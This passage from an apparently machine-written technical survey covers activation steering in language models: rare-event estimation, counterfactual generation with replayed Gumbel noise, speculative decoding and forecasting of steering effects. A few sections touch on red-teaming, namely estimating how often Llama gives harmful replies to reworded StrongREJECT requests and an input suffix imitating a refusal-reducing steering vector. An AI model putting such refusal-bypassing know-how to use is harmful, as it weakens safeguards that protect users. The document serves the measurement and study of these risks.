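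Direct sampling supports the higher estimates. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply in 100 tries for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the riskiest rewordings. The lowest estimates are harder to trust. Direct sampling can't practically confirm a rate of 5 in a trillion, and the estimate may be that low only because the steered model's harmful replies weren't the ones the original model was most likely to give.

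To forecast the worst case among n new requests, they used

P(at least one request has risk above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

where F(τ) is the share of evaluated requests whose risk is at most τ. If 99.9% of them have a risk of at most 0.1, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests exceeds 0.1 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

The researchers computed F from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and its forecasts matched the other 70% well. But a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups, so the test covered only new wordings of requests already used to compute F. Holding out whole requests would be a harder test. The formula also assumes that future requests resemble the evaluated ones, and it assigns zero probability to any risk higher than the highest one seen, unless we fit a curve to the tail.

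### Sampling only from the original model

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid dividing one model's probability by another's. Their method, which comes from molecular simulation, draws every token from the original model but spends more computing time on promising openings:

1. Start N partial replies, each with weight 1/N, and let the original model extend them to a checkpoint.
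2. Sort them into groups that should differ in how likely they are to end in the rare event. Early on, replies with similar internal states form a group. Later, the groups depend on a judge's score for the text so far.
3. Give each group about the same number of places, fill them by drawing from the group's members in proportion to weight, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
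4. Repeat until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of those in the event.

Suppose that 2 of 100 partial replies look promising. After step 3, there are 50 promising copies with a weight of 0.0004 each and 50 others with a weight of 0.0196 each. If five of the promising copies end up harmful and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. Like beam search, the method permanently drops some partial texts, but it transfers their weight to the copies that remain in the same group. The estimate is therefore unbiased however we form the groups, although poor groups make it noisy.

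Liu and colleagues compared this with their own implementation of Angell and colleagues' method and with the method from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which guides generation using learned estimates of how likely each partial text is to reach the target. One task was to estimate how often a small story-writing model continues a given opening with toxic text. Each run used 14,336 samples, and the reference value was 1.24 per 100,000. The first two columns of the table are also per 100,000.

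| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with no toxic story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| Weighted ensemble, internal states then judge | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, judge only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% |

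The averages are of little use for judging the methods, because the reference value comes from only 13 toxic stories among about a million samples. The spread between runs is more useful. Direct sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of 2.94, so the third method in the table is about 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. By the same calculation, Angell and colleagues' method is only 0.6 times as efficient, even though 45% of its samples were toxic. Very uneven weights among the toxic stories would explain that. With 40 runs, though, a few large estimates can dominate the standard deviation.

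On StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble's average estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26% in three categories, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But the proposal model in that comparison raised the rate of harmful replies in only one of the three categories. Its rates were 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4%, against 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25% for the original model. For that reason, and because there were only five runs each, the comparison is a weak test of what a well-chosen steered model can do.

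Liu and colleagues also criticise methods that sample from a second model because that model may not suit a later, broader definition of the event. They lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, and then estimated the new probability from the old samples. The weighted ensemble that combined internal states with the judge gave 28.5, while Angell and colleagues' method gave 12.1. An ideal sampler for the old event would never produce the newly included texts, so no reweighting can recover them. A steered model still gives those texts some probability, so its estimate remains unbiased, but a typical run produces too few of them. Drawing new samples with new settings would fix this but take more computation.

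*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes another approach that doesn't need access to a model's internal states. It uses a series of increasingly severe events and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each one from the one before. For example, six stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each give an overall probability of 1 in a million.

### Searching among internal states

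Some methods look for rare events among a model's internal states instead of among its texts. They are mostly used for a different problem, in which the input is random and the model always outputs its most probable token. For example, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often a given token is the most probable one in transformers with one, two or four layers, for tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

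One approach uses importance sampling over inputs. The other splits each recorded internal state into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns n states into n² artificial ones. Both beat direct sampling, and importance sampling was usually the more accurate of the two.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the token, and so gives an estimate of zero. It also requires the exact probability of every input. That requirement isn't a problem for steered models, because the original model can compute the probability of any reply. They object to the recombination method because uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

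Their own method starts with a population of internal states and scores each one by how close it is to producing the target token. At each stage, it raises the threshold score, discards the states below it, copies the rest, and changes the copies slightly while keeping them typical of a distribution fitted to states recorded on ordinary inputs. It estimates the token's probability by multiplying together the fractions of states that survive each stage. The estimate is biased if the distribution fits the recorded states poorly.

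The new method was more accurate than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models when the researchers weighted over- and underestimates about equally. When they weighted underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

### Using an unsteered model to speed up a steered one

Speculative decoding uses the ratio of two models' probabilities to save time. A fast draft model q proposes several tokens, and the slower target model p checks them all in one pass. As *LK Losses* (2026) sets out, the target accepts a proposed token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), so the overall acceptance rate for one token is

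Σ min(q(x), p(x))

Sharma (2026) notes in *When Is a Draft Accepted?* that the probability of accepting a draft token equals one minus the total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions, which is the amount of probability we would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. After a rejection, the program draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave less probability than the target model did. The final text follows the target model's distribution exactly, so a poor draft only slows generation.

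Suppose we steer the target model but not the draft model. Using the probabilities from the earlier pruning example, the draft model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the steered target gives them 0.37, 0.22 and 0.41. The acceptance rate is then 0.37 + 0.22 + 0.20 = 79%. Every rejected token is replaced by C, the only token that steering made more probable. If the acceptance rate were the same at every position, drafts of five tokens would yield an average of 3.6 tokens per pass of the target model, compared with six if the two models agreed perfectly.

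A real draft model is smaller than the target and already differs from it before steering. Steering the target can lower the acceptance rate by at most the total variation distance between the original and steered targets, which is 21 percentage points in this example. It can also raise the rate if it moves the target closer to the draft.

Steering changes acceptance more abruptly under greedy decoding. The target accepts a proposed token only if it is the target's own most likely token, so here it would always reject A and output C. Some systems relax this rule to save time. According to Sharma, one version accepts any token whose probability exceeds a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.8, the steered target would accept A, because 0.37 is more than 0.8 × 0.41. The output would then be the token the unsteered model prefers, so a relaxed rule can partly undo the steering.

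No one seems to have published acceptance rates for a steered target model with an unsteered draft model. Berdoz, Rheinboldt and Wattenhofer (2025) report the closest measurements in *Steering Pretrained Drafters during Speculative Decoding*, but they steered the draft model instead. Each time the target checked the drafted tokens, they computed a vector from the target's internal states and added it inside the draft model, which they had also fine-tuned to imitate the target.

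With a 160-million-parameter draft model for the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, random sampling produced 1.88 tokens per check. Fine-tuning the draft model raised this to 2.45, and adding steering raised it to 2.96. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose draft model already matched it well, the figures were 4.91, 4.78 and 5.00. A similar correction might help a draft model match a steered target, because the target's internal states would already include the effect of steering.

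## What the edited model would have written with the same random draws

Reweighting shows how often a model gives a certain kind of reply, but not how steering affected a particular text. Comparing a sample from the original model with one from the steered model doesn't show this either, because independent samples often differ even without steering. In the earlier example with "hot", "mild" and "cold", two independent draws from the original model give different words 49% of the time, compared with 59% when the second draw comes from the steered model.

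*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2025) separates the effect of the edit from chance by giving the original and edited models the same random numbers.

### Replaying the noise behind one token

Their method uses the Gumbel-max trick, which turns sampling into a search for the largest number. For each token w in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number g(w), the noise, and then picks the token with the largest total

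z(w) + g(w)

where z(w) is the logit. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which we can produce from a random number u between 0 and 1 as g = −log(−log u). About 89% of its values lie between −1 and 3. With noise of exactly this shape, each token wins as often as its softmax probability requires. All the randomness is in the noise, so we can keep the noise, change the model and choose again.

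The original logits of "hot", "mild" and "cold" are 2, 1 and 0, and steering raises the logit of "cold" to 1.5. The table shows two sets of noise values, with numbers in the same order.

| Noise | Original totals | Steered totals | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 1.1 | 2.2, 1.5, 1.1 | 2.2, 1.5, 2.6 | "hot" → "cold" |
| 0.9, −0.3, 0.4 | 2.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 2.9, 0.7, 1.9 | "hot" → "hot" |

Over all possible noise values, the choice changes 22% of the time, equal to the probability that "cold" gained. If steering had not changed the logits, the choice would always stay the same.

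### A new text or the same text

Switching on steering and drawing a new sample is an intervention, which shows what the steered model tends to write. A counterfactual starts from a text the original model wrote and describes what that text would have been if the model had been steered at the time. Ravfogel and colleagues take this distinction from Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, in which the two are different kinds of question.

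Suppose the original model wrote "hot". A new sample from the steered model could still be any of the three words. But if we replay the noise that led to "hot", we get "hot" 76% of the time, "cold" 24% of the time, and never "mild". Steering didn't change the odds between "hot" and "mild", so noise that favoured "hot" over "mild" before still does.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) describe this property, counterfactual stability, in general terms in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. Another token can replace the original one only if the edit multiplied its probability by a larger factor than the original token's. They warn that top-k and top-p sampling can break this rule. With k = 2, our steered model drops "mild", so replaying a text that contained "mild" may produce "hot", although steering did not make "hot" more likely relative to "mild".

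### Recovering the noise behind a text

If we generated the original text ourselves, we can store the noise, but saving one number per vocabulary token at every step would take a lot of memory. Chatzi and colleagues instead save the state of the random number generator and recompute the noise when they need it. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, already uses the Gumbel-max trick. It may therefore be simpler to run both models on the same prompt with the same random seed, which works as long as both runs draw their random numbers in the same order.

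For a text whose noise nobody stored, Ravfogel and colleagues infer noise that could have produced it, which they call hindsight Gumbel sampling. The calculation uses log-probabilities, which differ from logits only by a constant at each position:

1. Run the original model over the text to get the log-probability of every possible token at each position.
2. At each position, draw a winning total T from the Gumbel distribution. The noise for the token w that appears in the text is T − log p(w).
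3. For every other token u, draw noise from the same distribution, but only accept values below T − log p(u), so that w still wins.
4. Switch on steering and generate from the same prompt. At each position, add the stored noise to the steered model's logits and append the token with the largest total.

If the new text is longer than the original, the program draws fresh noise for the extra tokens. Running the last step without steering should reproduce the original text exactly, which is a useful way to check the code.

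Suppose the text says "hot", which has a log-probability of −0.41, and we draw T = 0.5. The noise for "hot" is then 0.91, and the noise for "cold", which has a log-probability of −2.41, must be below 2.91. Steering adds 1.5 to the logit of "cold", so "cold" now wins if its noise is above 1.41, which happens 17% of the time. This chance depends on T, and averaging it over draws of T gives the 24% from before. A text therefore has many possible counterfactuals, and we need to repeat the procedure to see how much they vary.

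### What one early change does to the rest

Suppose steering changes the sampled token at 2% of positions while the two texts are still identical. Half of the pairs of texts will have diverged within 35 tokens, and 87% within 100. After that, the two models have different contexts, so their probabilities would differ even if we switched steering off.

The noise also stops lining up with the words when one text has an extra word. If one text says "the room was hot" and the other "the room was very hot", every word after "very" comes one position late and is sampled with noise that was used for a different word in the first text. The two texts can then make the same point in different words, and a program that compares them token by token will find few matches.

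The length of the shared opening depends on how often steering changes a choice directly, while the total number of differences also includes those that follow from the first change. To count only direct changes, we can run the steered model over the original text and use the stored noise to check which token it would have chosen at each position, always continuing with the original token.

We can measure the knock-on effect by itself with a procedure that Chatzi and colleagues developed for a different question. They change one token in a finished text, such as the name of a captain in a story, and have the same model regenerate everything after it with the same noise. If we force the original model to make the first change that steering made, we can see how much of the later difference appears without any steering.

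Ravfogel and colleagues tested their method on GPT2-XL (2019) and LLaMA3-8B (2024), comparing texts from before and after steering, knowledge editing (changing the weights so that the model states a different fact) and instruction tuning. The edits had considerable side effects, altering completions unrelated to their purpose. Because both versions used the same random draws, chance in sampling can't explain those changes. However, most long completions diverge even if an edit directly changes only 2% of token choices, so a large difference between whole texts doesn't mean that the edit had a large effect on each token.

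Later papers have mostly used replayed noise for other purposes. For example, *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies it to an agent that controls a system, to work out what would have happened if the user had given different instructions. No one seems to have published a repeat of the side-effect tests on newer models.

### Judging an edit from paired samples

Sharing noise can also make it cheaper to measure whether steering improves accuracy. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that it leaves the expected difference between two models' scores unchanged but affects how much the measured difference varies:

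variance with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance of the scores

The covariance is positive when the same noise tends to make both models right or both wrong.

Suppose that a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and 65% of the time with steering. The expected difference is 5 points either way. With separate noise, the variance is 0.47. With shared noise, the steered model is right whenever the original is, and also in another 5% of draws, so the variance is only 0.05. We then need about a tenth as many samples for the same precision. (For a one-word answer we could simply read off the probabilities, so the saving matters more for longer answers.)

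The savings were smaller in experiments with multiple-choice questions. Sharing noise reduced the number of samples needed by 40% when estimating the difference in scores between Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to within about 3.4 percentage points on computer science questions. For very similar models, such as a model and a compressed copy of it, the saving reached 75%. When two models were very different, their scores had almost no correlation, and sharing noise saved no samples. A weakly steered model should resemble the original closely enough to benefit. Strong steering or long answers would probably reduce the benefit, because the two models' texts would diverge early.

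Pairing also changes how many answers steering seems to fix or break. In the yes-or-no example, steering seems to fix 26% of answers and break 21% when the two models use separate noise, but with shared noise it fixes 5% and breaks none. Some theorems in the proof-search experiments may also have gained or lost a proof by luck, and running both models with the same noise could show how many.

Sharing random draws can also change how models rank. When a judge compares models' answers in pairs, each model's share of wins depends on whether the models use the same draws. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with three models in which the one that ranks last with separate draws ranks first with shared draws. Both rankings are correct for infinitely many samples, but they measure different things. Anyone who ranks several steering strengths by pairwise preference could run into the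 same problem.

The ranking also differed between separate and shared noise in a test of six Llama models on 500 questions, with GPT-4o as judge. With separate noise, the 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit compressed copy tied for first place. With shared noise, their individual answers tied 24% more often, and the uncompressed model ranked first alone.

### Rewriting a student's work

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, use recovered noise to show students a better version of their own writing. They treat the student's text as if Llama-3.1-8B had written it and infer the noise behind each token. Then they change the target score in the prompt and generate a new version by picking the token with the largest

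z(w) + β g(w)

A larger β keeps the result closer to the student's text. They also train the model to write at a requested score level.

The table shows how similar the new versions were to the originals (1 means identical) and how well their scores matched the target (1 means perfect agreement). A separate language model did the scoring.

| Method | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: score match | Essays: similarity | Essays: score match |
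|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.305 | 0.188 |
| Prompt and replayed noise | 0.560 | 0.168 | 0.402 | 0.148 |
| Training | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| Training and replayed noise | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

Replaying the noise made the rewrites more similar to the originals in every comparison. It hardly affected the score match for summaries, but for essays it reduced the trained model's score match by a third.

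Four teachers each compared 50 pairs of rewritten summaries, one from the full method and one from an instruction to edit as little as possible. When they judged one version closer to the original, they chose the full method's 62% of the time. They didn't find the full method's versions significantly more useful overall.

These rewrites aren't strict counterfactuals. With fresh noise, multiplying the noise by β is the same as sampling at temperature β, and the values used, 0.1 for summaries and 0.05 for essays, are close to greedy decoding. The recovered noise is guaranteed to reproduce the student's words only when β is 1, so these settings might not reproduce the text even if nothing else changed. McNichols and colleagues also take a shortcut in the second step that always makes the winning total larger than the highest logit, whereas in the three-word example more than a fifth of real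 draws have a winning total below it.

A further experiment shows that reusing the same random draws does little to keep the texts similar once they diverge. With β = 1 and an untrained model, the average similarity was 0.61 when the prompt included the student's text and 0.33 when it didn't, so much of the similarity depended on having that text in the prompt.

Students don't write by sampling from Llama, and their mistakes are often improbable under the model, so the recovered noise partly reflects how badly the model fits their writing. The same would happen if we tested a steering vector on text written by people, but not if we used text sampled from the original model.

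### Other noise, other counterfactuals

The main objection is that a model's probabilities don't determine what it would have written after an edit. Many sampling procedures have the same probabilities but can produce different text from the edited model when given the same random draws.

One common alternative divides the line from 0 to 1 into an interval for each token, as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose interval contains a random point. With the tokens ordered "hot", "mild", "cold", the intervals end at 0.67, 0.91 and 1 for the original model and at 0.51, 0.69 and 1 for the steered model. A point at 0.6 therefore gives "hot" without steering and "mild" with it. The table shows what happens under this procedure and three others when the original token was "hot".

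| Procedure | "hot" | "mild" | "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed Gumbel noise | 76% | 0% | 24% |
| Same point on the line | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| New sample | 51% | 19% | 31% |
| New sample, stable tokens only | 62% | 0% | 38% |

The first two procedures reproduce both models' probabilities exactly but give different replacement words. The replacement can also depend on the order of the vocabulary. If "cold" came before "mild" on the line, the whole 24% would move to "cold".

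Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for the third procedure. If we regard sampling as truly random, the original text gives no information about what the model would have written from a different prompt, so we should just run the model again on that prompt. Beckers treats replayed Gumbel noise as a way of favouring texts close to the original, which is useful for some purposes but not others. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that token-level replay always raises the probability of the token that appeared, as it does here, from 51% to 76%.

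According to Beckers, both Ravfogel and colleagues and Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that stability isn't always appropriate. Stability also doesn't require Gumbel noise. In one of Beckers's examples, the second of three outcomes occurs, and a change then makes that outcome impossible and gives the other two probabilities of 40% and 60%. Replaying the Gumbel noise gives them 35% and 65% instead, a shift that stability doesn't require.

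The last row of the table shows Beckers's alternative, which draws a new sample from only the tokens that stability allows. If we apply it to every text the original model might write, "hot" appears in 41% of the results, but the steered model writes it 51% of the time, so the results overall don't match samples from the steered model. Beckers discusses changes to the prompt and leaves changes to the model for later work, but the same calculation applies to steering.

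The choice of procedure matters less for detecting side effects than for predicting words. If steering leaves every probability unchanged, replaying either kind of noise returns the original text, so any difference must come from the edit. And if the original and steered models each keep their own probabilities, the choice among "hot", "mild" and "cold" must change at least 22% of the time, however the two models' draws are paired. But when a replay turns "hot" into "cold", our only reason to predict "cold" rather than "mild" is the assumption about the noise.

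## Forecasting an edited model's text from token probabilities or prompts

Replaying noise shows how steering changes a particular text, but only after we have run the steered model. People choosing a steering vector and its strength would prefer a measurement that takes little compute and predicts what the steered model will write. Existing measurements predict average effects on short answers fairly well, but they are less reliable for single prompts and longer texts. No published study seems to have tested whether a forecast made for one decoding method holds for another.

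### The logit difference between two answers

The most common shortcut uses a multiple-choice question in which one answer fits the target behaviour and the other doesn't. For example, a question that tests for short-sightedness offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. We run the model to the point where it must write "A" or "B" and compute

m = z(matching answer) − z(other answer)

The steering effect is m with steering minus m without it. Bigelow and colleagues found that m, the log-odds of the two answers, changes linearly with α over a limited range. If the model chooses only between these two answers, an effect of 1 raises a 50% chance of the matching answer to 73%.

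*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures this effect in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and opinions. For each set, the steering vector is the difference between the model's internal states after the matching answer and after the other answer, averaged over 250 questions. On 500 other questions per set, steering moved m in the intended direction on average, but in the wrong direction for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

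These shares imply that the effect varies widely between prompts. If the effects follow a normal distribution and a third of them are negative, the average is only 0.43 standard deviations above zero, so it is a poor guide to the effect on any single prompt. The count also gives tiny and large shifts equal weight, and a shift in the right direction may not change the answer. For example, if m rises from −4 to −2, the chance of the matching answer rises only from 2% to 12%.

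Two properties of the training data predicted which sets would respond well. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector v and the difference d_i for each question:

agreement = (1/n) Σ (d_i·v) / (|d_i| |v|)

The agreement is 1 if all the differences point the same way. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel when averaged, which makes the steering vector shorter. When all the differences have the same length, the steering vector's length is that length times the agreement. In the sets that responded best, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, which corresponds to an agreement of about 0.5. In the worst sets it was more than four times as long, so the agreement was probably below 0.25.

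The other property is how well the steering direction separates the states for matching answers from the rest. The study projects all the states onto that direction and computes

d′ = |difference between the two group means| / √(average of the two variances)

With normal distributions, about 2% of each group lies on the wrong side of the midpoint when d′ = 4, and 31% when d′ = 1. Sets with higher agreement or higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

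Both properties rank behaviours rather than individual prompts. The study also built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, and these mostly worked well or badly on the same sets of questions. But the individual questions that responded varied much more between vectors, and some pairs of vectors had negatively correlated effects across questions.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores how well a concept aligns with the model's output layer and uses the score to predict how much steering raises a target token's probability. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that this score's rank correlation with steering effectiveness is between 0.86 and 0.91 across five models, and 0.78 when the data are pooled within models. The result fits the earlier calculation, in which a token's alignment with the vector determines its change in log-odds, but it still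 covers only the probability of one token.

### What happens when the model writes freely

A steering vector that changes a model's multiple-choice answer may not change its open-ended answer. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat towards accepting changes to its own programming. When asked to authorise a more formal tone, the steered model picked "Yes" from two options. Without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without authorisation.

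The researchers proposed measuring the likelihood of open-ended answers instead. For each of 50 prompts, GPT-4 wrote one answer that showed the behaviour and one that opposed it, and the researchers measured the likelihood of each with and without steering. They focused on cases where the original model least preferred the target behaviour. In the quarter of cases where this preference was weakest, Inference-Time Intervention raised the rescaled likelihood of truthful answers by 0.08 and lowered that of false ones by the same amount. A vector for short-sightedness lowered the likelihood of both short-sighted answers, by 0.02, and far-sighted ones, by 0.05.

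The second result would count as a success under a measure based only on the gap between the two answers, even though the model had become less likely to write either. The proposal can detect this drop, but it scores text written by GPT-4, so it shows how steering changes the ranking of given answers, not what the steered model writes.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) had 13 steered models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, write summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, published at the EACL conference in 2026. The table shows average scores for news summaries by the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters. The first two columns show results without steering.

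| Property | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for the property | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on a topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty (lower is simpler) | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Steering at α = 2 had a much larger effect on topic and sentiment than the prompt did, but strengths above 2 substantially reduced text quality in all the models. The models first invented facts that suited the target, such as good news for positive sentiment, and then repeated words associated with it. The toxicity vector sharply reduced quality above α = 1. At α = 5, even the topic scores fell, because the text had broken down. Strong steering degraded larger models less, and prompting them worked about as well as steering them.

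A logit difference can miss this breakdown because it compares only two tokens. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful change in logit difference at ordinary steering strengths. Extreme strengths improved the numerical scores, but the meaning of the text drifted.

Asking for the property in the prompt also reduces the steering strength needed. With Gemma 3 12B, Braun and colleagues needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift average sentiment by roughly 0.5 with steering alone, but a strength of only 0.5 when the prompt asked for the same sentiment. A strength chosen with a neutral prompt may therefore be too high for a user who already asks for a cheerful summary.

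### Forecasts from the first few tokens

The opening of a text may be a useful compromise when an answer token gives too little evidence and generating the full text takes too much computation. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* tests this on 1.4 million steered texts from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A language model labelled each text as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the text no longer answered the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise. Across all strengths, steering vectors based on average differences succeeded only 16 to 22% of the time.

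The method generates up to six tokens with steering and then runs the original model over the same tokens. Because the text is identical, any difference between the internal states must come from steering. A classifier made of many small decision trees uses these differences to predict the label. Its macro-F1 score was about 0.8 for concepts it had trained on and 0.7 for new ones. Macro-F1 averages an accuracy-like score across the three labels, and 1 is perfect.

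The classifier recognised at least 87% of over-steered texts, but mistook 20 to 37% of the successful ones for under-steered. The first two tokens accounted for more than three quarters of the information it used. The classifier was accurate enough to speed up the search for a good steering strength. Trying the 20 most promising strengths for each prompt achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% of the tokens.

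Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, instead predict success from two signals that they track through the whole text. The first is the branching factor, which converts the entropy at each step into an equivalent number of equally likely tokens and averages it over T steps:

B = (1/T) Σ exp(H_t), where H_t = −Σ p_t(w) log p_t(w)

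A branching factor of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. In practice, Jafari and colleagues include only the most probable tokens at each step.

The second signal measures whether the edit moves the model towards the words that the steering vector favours. Passing the vector alone through the output layer gives a distribution q over tokens. Doing the same with the internal state before and after the edit gives p and p̂. The signal is

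D = KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p̂ ‖ q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here averaged over tokens drawn from the first distribution. A positive D means that the edit has brought the model's prediction closer to q. In the earlier example with "meeting", "party" and "wedding", the vector alone gives the three words probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%, and the signals are as follows:

| α | Branching factor | D |
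|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.13 |

D alone can't distinguish useful from excessive steering here, because it is high at both α = 2 and α = 4. The branching factor can, because it falls well below its original value at α = 4. D can also help when the branching factor doesn't distinguish two settings. Jafari and colleagues show two hand-picked settings that steered Gemma-2-9B towards Christianity with almost the same branching factor. D rose clearly only in the setting with the higher quality score (0.22, compared with 0.11).

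In their main experiment, the researchers steered two Gemma-2 models towards nine concepts, such as London, anger and weddings, and had them write 30 tokens after "I think". Two language models scored each text on how well it expressed the concept and how coherent it was, and the researchers multiplied each judge's two scores. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict this combined score from the two signals and the steering strength. On unseen settings, it explained 47% of the variance in one judge's combined scores and 54% in the other's.

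Some of that predictive power may come from the steering strength, which was one of the inputs. The signals also covered all 30 tokens of each text, so this experiment doesn't test the paper's conclusion that such signals can predict success before the text is finished.

### Can a prompt replace a steering vector?

If some prompt made the original model behave exactly like the steered one, we could use that prompt to forecast the effect of steering. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt produces the steered model's internal states.

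Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so we can list them all, while internal states are vectors of continuous numbers. At a given layer, the states that prompts can produce are therefore a tiny subset of all possible vectors. Adding a steering vector almost certainly moves a state outside this subset.

To prove this, Mishra and colleagues compare the steered state h̃(s) for one prompt with the ordinary state h(s′) for another:

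g = |h(s′) − h̃(s)|²

The prompt s′ reproduces the steered state only if g is zero. The proof then has three steps:

1. The network's calculations are analytic, which means that a power series describes them near every point. So g is an analytic function of the model's weights and the steering vector.
2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with probability zero.
3. Without steering, g compares the ordinary states of two different prompts. An earlier theorem shows that these almost surely differ, so g isn't zero everywhere.

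If we draw the starting weights and the vector at random, the chance of an exact match is therefore zero. A second theorem extends this to vectors computed from the model's own average states. A third shows that if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the states almost surely differ again at the next.

The theorems assume smooth activation functions, weights initialized at random from a continuous distribution, a finite number of training steps and exact arithmetic. The proof doesn't cover the rounding that real computers do, although a test with 4-bit weights gave similar results. More importantly, the proof rules out only exact matches. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are almost surely different, but they are within 0.001 of each other about once in 500 draws. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can get to a match.

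The experiments used three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, ten prompts for each of two steering vectors, and greedy decoding. One experiment attempted to reconstruct a prompt from the model's internal states by checking every token in the vocabulary at each position. This recovered the original prompt from unsteered states, but no token matched the steered states, even at the first position. The closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, so the model gave an unsteered reply.

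That test covers only prompts of the same length, so in another they put up to 64 examples of steered behaviour before the question. With 32 or more examples, the model began to behave like the steered one, but its internal states moved further from the steered states. Quite different states can therefore produce similar behaviour. They can also produce the same odds, so the theorem doesn't contradict the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, which combines steering with examples in the prompt.

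Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, searches directly for inputs that imitate a steering vector. The method records the steered states at a few token positions between the user's prompt and the reply. It then adds a suffix to the prompt and minimises

L = Σ |state with the suffix − steered state|²

where the sum runs over those positions and four layers. At each step, gradients suggest replacements for the suffix's tokens, and the program tries a random selection of them and keeps the suffix with the lowest L. A "soft" version replaces the tokens with continuous vectors that need not correspond to any word. Akar uses it as an upper bound on how well a suffix could match the steered states.

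A suffix of ordinary tokens almost perfectly reproduced the effect of a steering vector for answering in German, and it transferred well to other prompts and models. The match was weaker for a vector that reduces refusals, and it depended on how success was measured.

These results are compatible with the theorem, because L can be small without being zero. The counting argument doesn't apply to soft suffixes, because they can vary continuously. Mishra and colleagues also tried prefix tuning, which optimises continuous vectors too, but it did not reproduce the steered states.

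German is an easy test because a plain request to answer in German would often work too. Two German replies can also differ in every word, so matching the language is not enough to predict the text. The method needs the steered states as its target, so it saves no work unless the suffix transfers to new prompts. Even a suffix that reproduced the text might give it a different log-probability than steering does, so beam search could rank the candidates differently.

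Mishra and colleagues warn against treating a behaviour produced by steering as evidence that users could produce it with a prompt. Akar's German suffix shows that prompts can produce some of these behaviours, so each behaviour has to be tested separately.

### The same forecast under different decoders

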